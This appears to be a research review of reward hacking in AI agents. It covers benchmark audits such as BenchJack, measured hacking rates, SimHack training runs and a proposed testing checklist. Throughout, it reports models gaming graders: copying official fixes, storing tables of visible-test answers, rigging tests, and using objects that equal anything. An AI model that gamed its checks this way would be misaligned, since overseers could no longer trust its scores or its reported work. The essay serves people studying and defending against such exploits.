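An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a program that scores the results, and developers can use the same kind of setup to compute rewards in training. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team's automated exploit agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks and about 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

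A month later, the team described its method in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark computes its scores and where the scoring program handles material that a tested model could control. It then looks for flaws in those places, writes an exploit, and refines it to raise the score.

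The exploit has to use the benchmark's official entry point, and it may rely only on information and actions that a model would have in a normal evaluation. These rules limit the exploit as the perturbation budget limits changes to an image. Since the exploit doesn't attempt the tasks, any points it gets are grader errors, so nobody has to judge its outputs one by one.

BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and scored below 90% only on AgentBench. OSWorld was one of the nine, so more of that benchmark was exploitable than the April figure of 73%.

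The tool reported 219 flaws. In some benchmarks, a model could access the reference answers, or the scorer ran code that the model had written. In others, the scorer accepted answers based on loose text matching, or a language-model judge might follow instructions hidden in the answer. Most flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Complete breaks most often occurred because the agent and the scorer shared an environment, or because the scorer relied on output the agent could alter.

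The audit shows that these graders can be exploited, but it doesn't show that the models on the leaderboards cheated, because BenchJack was instructed to cheat and studied the scoring code first. Wang and colleagues do cite a known case of cheating by IQuest-Coder-V1, whose claimed score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, was 81.4%. It copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' histories.

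Wang and colleagues also had a second agent patch the flaws. The original exploits then scored close to zero almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched the patched benchmarks again, only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, was still highly vulnerable. A developer who had only rerun the old exploit would have thought the benchmark was fixed. Designers of language-model defenses made the same mistake when they tested against fixed lists of old attacks.

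The four benchmarks that improved started with better designs, such as strong isolation between agent and scorer. Three rounds of attack and repair brought all four below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld reached 0%. The 0% result shows only that BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, although Wang and colleagues call them unhackable. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may miss the same exploits.

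### The same shortcuts with different models

BenchJack searches for exploits on purpose, whereas *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take shortcuts without being asked. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as searching logs and building a small machine-learning pipeline. Each task could be solved honestly, but models could also cheat, for example by reading a file of precomputed answers or inventing results that a shallow check would accept. Thaman logged every command and used fixed rules to flag exploits.

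DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The two share a base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. A tester who had tried only V3 might have concluded that the tasks had almost no usable shortcuts.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. The finer figures also need some caution, because Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on one family of tasks but describes only 60 separately scored steps per family, and a single exploit in 60 steps would be 1.7%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between the two models.

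Thaman then made the tasks harder by adding data and decoys and tightening time limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. A typical honest solution now took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table gives the share of cases with an exploit for some of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
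| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but no model's rate fell. Thaman argues that models turn to exploits when honest work becomes hard compared with the shortcut. The rate also rose sharply when tasks formed chains of five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the model can't confirm that its work is correct.

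A low reward hacking rate can also come from a model's training, as it did with the Claude models. Their training included reinforcement learning as well as work on safety and helpfulness, but they used none of the shortcuts that o3 used in the same standard tasks. Their 0% rate is evidence of how those models behave, but it is almost no evidence of how hard the grader is to exploit.

The highest rates come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In 2025 it found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked their graders in its tests. According to Buntz, in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the rate reached 100% of attempts on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function. That figure is not an overall rate for either model, but it shows how high the rate can go when a model can see how its score is computed.

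Thaman also tested a hardened version of the benchmark, with less file access and stricter checks. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved about as many tasks as before. These changes are useful protection against existing models. But none of those models had trained against the hardened version, and no attacker like BenchJack searched it for exploits, so it may have weaknesses that the 0.8% doesn't reflect.

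### Longer searches against visible tests

Some coding agents improve a program over many rounds, using the number of passed tests to decide what to keep. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined whether more rounds bring such a program closer to what the user asked for. Their 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a written specification and tests that each cover one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

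Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test results did not close as the search continued. In several settings it grew, especially among the worst tenth of programs. The effect of the search method varied by agent. With OpenAI's Codex agent, a method that builds a tree of alternative programs gave the best hidden-test results, but with the open-source agent OpenCode the same method gave the largest gap. Claude Code had a gap of about 43 to 48 points under all three methods.

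In one run, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. At one point it had a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and 0% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it had the higher visible score. If the run had stopped earlier, its output would have been a real, half-working compiler, and the tests would have looked like a reasonable reward.

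Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often the agent wrote separate pieces that each passed their own tests but didn't work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping feature couldn't use columns that its joining feature had created. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden test scores, probably because they found it harder to build a complete system. The gap therefore doesn't measure how often models hack, as Thaman's figures do, although in both cases the reward is higher than the work deserves.

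Zhao and colleagues also gave the agents visible tests that combined features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests can help an agent that is capable of the work, but they don't reliably remove the gap.

### When hacking takes over a training run

These experiments measured finished models, or agents improving one program. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tracked hacking during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. They recorded 325 runs with 33 training recipes, for a total of more than 19 million rollouts. Each recipe consisted of a starting model, a set of problems in a given order, and settings such as the learning rate.

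Each environment had a known loophole. In one, the model could supply its own test function, and the grader would run it. In the other, the model could hard-code the answers to the examples in the problem statement. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution. The researchers didn't have to teach the models about either loophole before training.

They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks, or the last step if a run never reaches half. For the first loophole, the count of hacks includes failed attempts and correct programs that come with a rigged test.

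Deng and colleagues show that a model's rate of hacking before training does not determine when it reaches onset, although earlier work had found that rate informative. A policy with a higher initial rate could take substantially longer to reach onset, and one that hardly hacked at first could pick up the exploit and amplify it quickly. In the environment with visible examples, many early programs were wrong but happened to pass the examples. Programs that clearly stored answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training.

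The recipe also made a large difference with the same starting model. More rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier, presumably because rare hacks turn up sooner. But onset is measured in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as many samples as one with 16, so an earlier onset may not mean that the model needed fewer samples.

Training on easy problems first and hard ones later, a common practice, also made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. The way GRPO calculates advantages makes this plausible. A hack has a normalized advantage of about 3.9 if the other 15 programs in its group fail, but only about 0.9 if eight of them are correct. The same hack is therefore reinforced much more strongly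 on a problem that the model can't solve correctly.

The learning rate may have had the largest effect. Most of the 4-billion-parameter recipes used a rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$, and one used $3 \times 10^{-5}$. For the lower rate, the paper's comparisons of onset times all show an error of exactly zero, probably because none of those runs reached onset and all were assigned the last step as their onset time. If so, cutting the learning rate by a little more than half kept hacks below half of the rollouts for the entire run, with the loophole still open. These runs could still have had a high hacking rate.

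### Predicting onset from other runs

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict onset without running the full training. For each problem $i$ at step $t$, it stores the probabilities $S_{i,t}$ that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. It draws the outcomes of that step's $G_{i,t}$ rollouts at random and then updates the probabilities:

$$B_{i,t} \sim \mathrm{Multinomial}(G_{i,t},\, S_{i,t}), \qquad S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

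The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes $B_t$ for all the problems in the batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others. The real implementation applies this update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The simulator fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to real runs, then simulates a new recipe many times to get a range of onset times.

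The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes on the larger one. For comparison, they split the ten real runs of each recipe in half and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The table gives the average error of each method.

| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error using five real runs | Error using SimHack |
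|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 17% | 13% |
| Random order 2 | 28% | 14% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 27% | 8% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 45% | 18% |
| Easiest problems first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 40% | 19% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 22% | 8% |

The middle column shows how much the results depend on luck. Even with the same recipe, the results of five runs were often a poor guide to the next five, and a single run would be a worse guide.

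SimHack also helped the researchers choose safer orders for the problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the four orders they selected than with four ordinary ones, and the models wrote slightly more correct programs before that point. The loophole was the same in every case, so a team that stopped training at a fixed step could see little hacking with one order and a policy dominated by hacks with another.

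The experiments covered only two small models, two loopholes and one pool of programming problems, so the effects may differ in size in large commercial runs. Even so, the experiments show that hacking rates on the same grader can vary widely with settings that developers routinely change.

### Models that were told about the hacks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which found that models that learned to hack coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The training environments were real ones that Anthropic used in production, but the researchers gave the models knowledge of the hacks. They either described the hacks in the prompt or first trained the models on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that explained how the hacks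 worked.

Anthropic's team reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks without such help. A replication with open models helps explain why. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute built programming environments with the same hacks. Before reinforcement learning, base models never used the hacks unless they were given a description of them, and models trained on the synthetic documents used them only very rarely, so there was little hacking for training to reinforce.

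The table shows which models learned to hack during reinforcement learning.

| Help the models received | Olmo (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Synthetic documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, neither GPT-OSS model learned to use them in either of its two training runs. A developer who saw only those four runs might have judged the environments safe, although the researchers had built three hacks into them. Adding a description to the prompt changed the result, even though the prompt also asked the models not to use the hacks.

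Golechha and colleagues also ran controls without helping the models, but they closed the loopholes in those runs. The controls therefore don't show how often the models would have found the hacks by themselves.

Other settings affected how quickly hacking appeared. In one set of runs, Golechha and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt, and the model learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked for it and latest when the prompt forbade it. Hacking also appeared sooner with a lower KL penalty. In some long runs, the model learned to hack, then its reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more reliably than before. A test during the collapse could easily have been misleading.

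Whether a run learns to hack also depends partly on luck. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), another study of how hacking spreads to other bad behavior, compares runs that learned to hack with runs that never did. *Countdown-Code* found that a model can learn to hack from supervised training in which only 1% of the examples contain hacks, and that later reinforcement learning brings the behavior back and strengthens it. Two models with nearly the same training data could therefore give opposite impressions of how easily the same reward can be hacked.

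Other models found exploits without help. During the development of *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, models in early training runs copied reference solutions that had accidentally been left in the environments, some in the projects' histories and others in spare copies of the code. The developers removed these files and protected the tests. The models in SimHack's experiments also found their loopholes in ordinary training. These exploits were easy to find because a coding model might well try copying a nearby file or storing a visible answer anyway.

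### What a clean run says about another recipe

A run that ends in hacking proves that the exploit exists and that this recipe can reach it. A clean run is much weaker evidence, even about its own recipe. If 95% of a recipe's runs ended in hacking, one in 20 would still be clean, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a single clean run rules out only recipes in which more than 95% of runs hack. Five clean runs lower that limit to 45%, and ten lower it to 26%.

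These limits apply only to the recipe that was tested. A clean run is some evidence that a weaker version, with fewer steps or a lower learning rate, would also be clean. It is much less informative about a stronger version, and for other changes it is often unclear which version is stronger. For instance, few developers would have guessed that a standard easy-to-hard task order makes hacking start earlier.

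Switching to a newer model also changes the training recipe. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward bad behavior. If a run with last year's model showed no reward hacking, that may only mean the model couldn't find the exploit.

SimHack shows that evidence can carry over from one recipe to another, since runs of a small model predicted when a larger one would start to hack. But the small model had hacked in those runs, and a run without any hacks would have provided no data on how one hack leads to the next.

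## Does exploitable mean exploited?

If ordinary reinforcement learning is a weak search, a low hacking rate reveals little about the reward. But the flaws that the search missed also did no damage in that run. Anyone who argues from adversarial examples to a danger in training therefore has to show more than that flaws exist. Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

1. Reward models and automatic graders give some bad outputs higher scores than good ones.
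2. A strong enough search can find such outputs.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including these.
4. Ordinary training runs search well enough to find them and make them common.
5. A policy that produces them causes serious harm.

Premises 1 and 2 have strong support, since targeted search found large flaws in nearly every reward model that researchers attacked and in most of the audited benchmarks. But they are not guaranteed to hold, and a narrow grader that checks for an exact answer may have no flaw that matters. Premise 3 follows from the training objective, as long as the policy samples the output.

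The first two premises are enough to show that a low hacking rate can understate exploitability. This conclusion is strongest where premise 4 fails, because if a run found every flaw, its hacking rate would reflect them. Premises 4 and 5 matter for whether the flaws will ever cause trouble, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about those two premises.

### Training against a vulnerable helper

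The best-known argument for premise 4 is in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. It distinguishes the main AI system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, that train or check it. When the main system trains on a helper's feedback, exploiting the helper is part of its training objective, and the essay uses this to explain why reward hacking is so common.

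The essay rates several training methods by the main system's ability to exploit its helper and its incentive to do so. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and plain imitation of human examples both get "medium" for ability. Reinforcement learning gets a high rating for incentive, so its overall risk is rated high, while imitation gets a low rating for incentive, so its overall risk is rated low to medium. The essay acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but they show that its argument depends mainly on incentive.

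Its main evidence that the exploiting system need not be very capable comes from Go. FAR.AI researchers and their collaborators trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo. The adversary used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. An adversary that started from random play was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or after 6% when playing against a version hardened against an earlier attack.

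This is good evidence for premises 1 and 2 but weaker for premise 4. In Go, the adversary gets a reward only if KataGo loses, so training the adversary is a targeted search for KataGo's failures. A language model, however, can earn a high reward by writing a good answer, and the over-trained policies of Bukharin and colleagues mostly did.

### Feedback that follows the policy

In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) doesn't need a robust reward model, only one that is right, on average, about the current policy's outputs. If the policy starts to exploit a flaw, the bad outputs appear in the next batch that people label, and the updated reward model stops rewarding them. Each batch of labels therefore makes it safe to optimize a little further. On this view, training with a vulnerable reward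 model takes more labels, but performance degrades gradually.

A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose people label 300 of the policy's outputs in each round. If 1% of outputs are hacks, the chance that the labelers see at least one is 95%. If 0.01% are hacks, the chance is 3%, but hacks that rare hardly affect the policy's average quality. Labelers are therefore most likely to catch a hack when it has become common enough to affect that average.

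Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the essay, accepted much of this. He agreed that the policy is the end product, so flaws in the reward model are harmless if the feedback still produces a good policy. He thought that, at worst, ordinary RLHF would move from one exploit to another and produce a model that was useless but probably not very dangerous. His main reply was that the number of labels needed could matter enormously. Suppose exploits are combinations of 20 features, each present or absent. A reward model that learns about each feature separately might need about 20 corrections, while one that learns only about the exact combination it was shown might need a million.

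The evidence is mixed on whether fixing some exploits protects against others. The reward models that Bukharin and colleagues repaired withstood longer training, so corrections generalize to some extent. But Tamber and colleagues' reward model was still vulnerable to word swaps after being hardened against crude edits, and repairs to benchmarks often left other exploits in place.

Greenblatt also pointed out that direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, which might avoid the problem. Gleave suspected that the hacking would only become implicit. The 2024 study of overoptimization in direct alignment methods supports Gleave's suspicion, since it found the same rise and fall in quality.

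The objection holds only if labels arrive before an exploit takes over and people can recognize the exploit. Gleave doubted that developers could collect labels fast enough for tasks that require superhuman ability, where training would be longer and the labels harder to give. If people can't judge the outputs at all, an automated overseer has to supply the correction, and the policy can exploit the overseer too.

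The objection also doesn't apply to a frozen reward, because the same flaw can keep producing reward for the whole run. Most of the experiments in which hacking took over used a frozen reward model or grader. For programming tasks, the nearest equivalent to fresh human feedback is a developer who reads the outputs and repairs the tests during training.

Even after timely correction, a model may still be able to recognize what flawed tests would accept. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. In some runs, they switched to complete tests partway through training, which suppressed the hacking, as Greenblatt's argument predicts. But when they asked the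 model about particular solutions, it could still judge whether the flawed tests would accept them and explain why, and hacking returned quickly when they restored those tests. When they closed only some of the loopholes, the model switched to the ones still open.

This matches Gleave's earlier worry that later training may only hide a bad behavior instead of removing it. One remedy Gleave proposed is to correct the reward model and then return the policy to a checkpoint from before the exploit, so that the final policy has never been rewarded for it. This would require more training, but the experiment suggests that it could be worthwhile.

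### Agents that don't try to fool their graders

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a well-trained agent might not need a robust grader. He compares a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. At first they behave alike. As they become more intelligent, the second child looks for ways to earn a good judgment without the work, and eventually finds a flaw in how his mother judges. The first child has no reason to look for one, because fooling his mother, or himself, wouldn't get any work done.

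Similarly, an agent that wants to make diamonds would avoid plans that merely trick it into expecting diamonds. It might sometimes misjudge a plan, but it wouldn't search for the plans it overrates most. Turner, who wrote the first of two essays on this with Garrett Baker, thinks a design is doomed if the agent's only aim is a high grade, because no grader will withstand a very capable agent trying to fool it.

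Turner was writing about what a trained agent wants, and did not object to using a grader in training. The argument is relevant to premise 4 because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, and a model that doesn't want to fool its grader will sample fewer deliberate exploits. The two Claude models in Thaman's standard tasks took none of the available shortcuts, and may be an example of this.

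Rohin Shah replied that the problem reappears when developers try to instill the right aim. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for the pictures, it may come to want pictures, and will then pursue them with all its ability. Steven Byrnes made the related point that an agent's idea of a diamond may differ from its programmer's. In that case, what looks like an exploit to the programmer would look to the agent like a clever way to make diamonds.

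Turner answered objections of this kind by arguing that developers need accurate rewards only for the situations an agent encounters in training, which is far less demanding than accurately grading every possible plan. He is right, and Greenblatt's position is similar. Both are concerned with the outputs the policy writes. If the detector is reliable, a hacking rate measures errors on just those outputs, so on this view it is the right measurement for the current policy, though it doesn't guarantee the same rate for the next one.

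A model's good intentions may keep a flawed reward from being exploited for a while, but training on that reward may wear them away, because it reinforces a hack whether or not the model meant to cheat. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, their model had to sort a list. At training step 20 it did so. At step 40 it returned the object that equals anything and took this for a legitimate solution. By step 80 it had doubts, and at step 140 it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. This is a single example chosen to illustrate a trend, but it shows how a model could start with an innocent mistake and end up reasoning about its grader.

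### How a learner differs from an attacker

An attacker succeeds only by making the system fail, whereas a policy earns reward for anything that scores well and tends to take the route it already knows best. Suppose that on some problem a policy writes correct solutions with probability $c$, hacks with probability $h$ and failures with probability $f$. The grader gives 1 to correct solutions and hacks and 0 to failures. If a separate logit controls each kind of output, the gradient of the average reward $V = c + h$ is $c(1-V)$ for the first logit and $h(1-V)$ for the second. Since $1 - V = f$, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the ratio of correct solutions to hacks by

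$$\Delta \log\frac{c}{h} = \eta\, f\,(c-h)$$

Whichever is more common at the start increases its lead. The table shows the results of applying this rule with exact gradients until only about 1% of outputs are failures.

| Problem | Correct at start | Hacks at start | Correct at end | Hacks at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 1% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

Both rows have the same grader and initial hacking rate. On the easy problem, more training reduces hacking, so a low rate at the end of the run would be genuine, but the developer could infer nothing from it about harder problems.

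This protection disappears if the policy can't do the task honestly, as happened when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on competition mathematics. It also disappears if hacks score higher than good answers, which is common with learned reward models. A long enough run with a weak KL penalty will then favor the hack even on an easy problem. The calculation treats each problem separately, but in a real run hacks learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

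An attacker also has more outputs to choose from than an ordinary policy. TOMPA could submit strings of word fragments that no language model would write, but an ordinary policy has to learn to produce an exploit before it can be rewarded for it. This limit protects well against gibberish, especially with a strong KL penalty, but less well against exploits that make sense as text or code, because a more capable policy can write more of those.

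Information can make up for a lack of skill. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a main system may know only roughly how its helper works, be able to query it, or have its weights and source code. A coding agent that can open the scoring script is close to the last case. Descriptions of hacks have a similar effect. Golechha and colleagues found that their models learned to hack after reading about the loopholes. A published account of an exploit might also help a future model that trains on it to hack, although none of these experiments tested that.

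The standard of success is different too. A defense against adversarial examples must hold on every input, because the attacker will choose one where it fails. Training can tolerate some reward errors, since a reward that is wrong on one output in a million will barely change the average update. But if the reward model is frozen and the rare output scores far above the rest, further optimization can make that output common, as a modest cut in $\beta$ did in the earlier example.

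Whether a low hacking rate is good enough also depends on how the policy and the reward model are used after training. A policy that hacks once in a million tasks would hack about 1,000 times in a billion, which may be acceptable if the result is a clumsy summary but not if it is an action that nobody can undo. If developers later use the same reward model to screen a capable model's actions, it must withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, as it would against an attacker.

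### Sudden hacking in more capable models

Alexander Pan and colleagues showed in 2022 that hacking can appear abruptly as agents improve. They varied the agents' network size, action precision, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behavior shifted at a threshold and the true reward fell sharply. The agents were not modern language models, so the result is best read as an early demonstration that a more capable agent may hack even if a weaker one did not.

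Recent hacks by language models fit this pattern. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, many of them would have been too difficult for any model before 2024, even one inclined to try. The essay predicts that the rate of a difficult hack will jump once models can carry it out.

To see why a jump is likely, suppose a hack takes 20 steps, an honest solution takes 40, and a single mistake ruins either one.

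| Chance of getting each step right | Hack succeeds | Honest solution succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | practically never |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.00006% |
| 90% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 67% |

Between the second and third rows, the hack's success rate rises from less than one in 1,000 attempts to one in eight. A developer who had tested only the weaker model would have had almost no warning. But as the model improves further, the honest solution's success rate catches up, and the incentive to hack shrinks. More capability can therefore increase hacking on a given task and later reduce it.

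That may help reconcile findings that seem to conflict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* starts from the view that hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Its explanation is that a reward reduces many different behaviors to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, and optimization then favors whichever is easier to produce. This hypothesis implies more hacking only while cheating remains easier than doing the work.

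SpecBench, the coding benchmark with visible and hidden tests, showed the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues compared each model's average gap between the two kinds of test with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used as a rough measure of capability. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the strongest had one. This is evidence against the idea that capability always makes a flawed reward more misleading. It doesn't show that stronger models are less able to exploit a grader, because the gap mostly reflects incomplete work.

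Developers also tend to give better models harder tasks, so the honest route may remain longer than the hack, and models could stay near the middle rows of the table however much they improve. Thaman's results are consistent with this, since making the tasks harder raised hacking rates even though the available exploits didn't change.

A threshold can also appear within a single run. In the main experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the score on complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. The hacking rate rose to about 65% over the last sixty steps. Before that, the model had become better at judging whether solutions were correct, then at predicting what the flawed tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit them. Checkpoints that scored high on these three tasks but hacked little tended to come before heavy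 hacking. Removing the directions corresponding to this knowledge from the model's activations reduced hacking and left coding ability mostly intact, which suggests that the knowledge contributes to hacking.

A developer who stopped training before the last sixty steps would have had a fairly good model with a low hacking rate. That rate would have been accurate for that model, but it would not have stayed low if training had continued a little longer.

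### Whether the hacking would be harmful

Even if ordinary training does find the flaws, Greenblatt thinks the result would usually be benign, because a policy that exploits a reward model's errors would mostly be less useful. Such failures would also show up early, since simple models can produce them, and companies would have a commercial reason to fix them. For example, openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" ruined the training run, but the model obviously didn't work.

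The FAR.AI essay itself gives an example of a harmless exploit. A self-driving car gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. The reward is exploitable, but the worst result is a delay. The harm from a flaw depends on what the highest-scoring bad behavior does, which an attack's success rate doesn't measure.

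Some evidence from coding environments is less reassuring. The models that Anthropic's researchers taught about hacks behaved badly in unrelated tests after learning to use the hacks. Beigi and colleagues also found that checkpoints with more knowledge of how to exploit the coding tests did worse on separate tests for misaligned behavior. Because that comparison is between checkpoints, exploit knowledge and misaligned behavior could simply both have risen as training went on. Still, Greenblatt's expectation that hacking does little beyond making a model less useful now looks too optimistic, at least for models that learn to cheat knowingly.

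Greenblatt limited the argument to low-stakes settings, where developers can correct a mistake after it happens. In a high-stakes setting, a single bad action could do lasting damage that retraining would come too late to prevent. A reward model that was never seriously wrong could help there by blocking bad outputs before they took effect, but none of the reward models that researchers have attacked is close to that reliable.

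## How to test a reward so that a low hacking rate means something

Carlini and colleagues drew on years of broken defenses to turn the usual mistakes into a checklist for testing image classifiers, and most of it also applies to rewards. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses fail at least one. Popovic and colleagues later confirmed that an ineffective defense can pass a similar checklist.

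| Advice for image defenses | Counterpart for a reward | Status for rewards |
|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Define a hack, and say what the policy may know, write and use | In use in benchmark audits |
| Attack the complete defense | Search against the final reward, with every penalty and filter in place | In use in benchmark audits |
| Keep the worst result for each image | Count a prompt as safe only if every search fails on it | Proposal (researchers have run several searches but reported them separately) |
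| Double the number of attack steps | Add steps and rollouts until the success rate levels off | Tried on a text retriever |
| Remove the limit on changes | Drop the KL penalty and allow any text | Tried |
| A larger budget should not weaken an attack | More steps or a smaller $\beta$ should not lower the score reached | Proposal |
| Attacks without gradients should not beat attacks with them | RL should not beat a gradient search over the same outputs | Proposal (existing comparisons used different outputs) |
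| Attack a deliberately broken model | Plant a flaw and see whether the search finds it | Partly tried (researchers have planted flaws, mainly to study hacking) |

### What the test covers

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. Someone attacking a reward wants a bad output with a high score, so the tester has to define "bad" before looking at the results. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in 2025 that an evaluation has a problem whenever a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood that it was cheating. By that definition, an incorrect program that happens to pass incomplete tests also counts as a hack.

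The threat model should also specify whether the policy can read the scoring code or has seen descriptions of exploits, since either makes hacking much easier. It should include the policy's tools, the maximum length of its outputs, and how far the policy may drift from the base policy.

The search has to run against the same reward that training will use, including any length penalty, format check or filter. If the judge is a language model whose scores vary between calls, the tester should average several scores for each output, so that one lucky score doesn't count as an exploit. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking the attack by fixing the randomness. If the search can't fool the judge even then, the search is probably faulty.

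They also ask for a defense's accuracy on ordinary images. Rewards need a similar check, because a reward that gives every output the same score produces no hacking but also no learning. Reports of a low hacking rate should therefore include the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons and how much the measured reward and the gold score rose during training.

### How hard to search

Developers should test a reward with different kinds of search. Tamber and colleagues ran three editing searches that nearly always fooled their unhardened reward model. When they instead inserted unrelated sentences into good responses, the score rose only 2.3% of the time. A developer who had tried only insertions would have thought the reward model was nearly perfect.

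Suppose $h_a(x)$ is 1 if search $a$ finds a hack on prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise. For a set $X$ of prompts, the tester should report

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_a h_a(x)$$

and not the success rate of the best single search, just as Athalye and colleagues recommended for images.

Counting a prompt as hacked if any search succeeds also makes the judge's mistakes add up. If a judge wrongly calls 2% of good outputs hacks, and ten searches each submit one good output per prompt, about 18% of prompts will have at least one false success. People therefore need to read the successes before counting them.

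Carlini and colleagues recommend deciding how long to search by doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate doesn't rise. For a reward, the tester can double the training steps and the rollouts per prompt. The tester should also report a curve of the success rate against KL divergence, because a reward could look safe at 5 nats and fail on most prompts at 10. A flat curve may still reflect a limit of the method. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, restarted a stalled attack and got further. The tester should therefore try new starting points and other methods before stopping.

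Removing every limit on the attack is a good check for images but works less well for rewards, because a strict grader might give no bad output a high score. An unlimited search should at least reach the highest score the reward model is known to have given. If a known good answer scores 17 and the search never gets above 9, the search isn't maximizing the reward, so its failure to find hacks is little evidence that none exist.

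### Signs of a broken search

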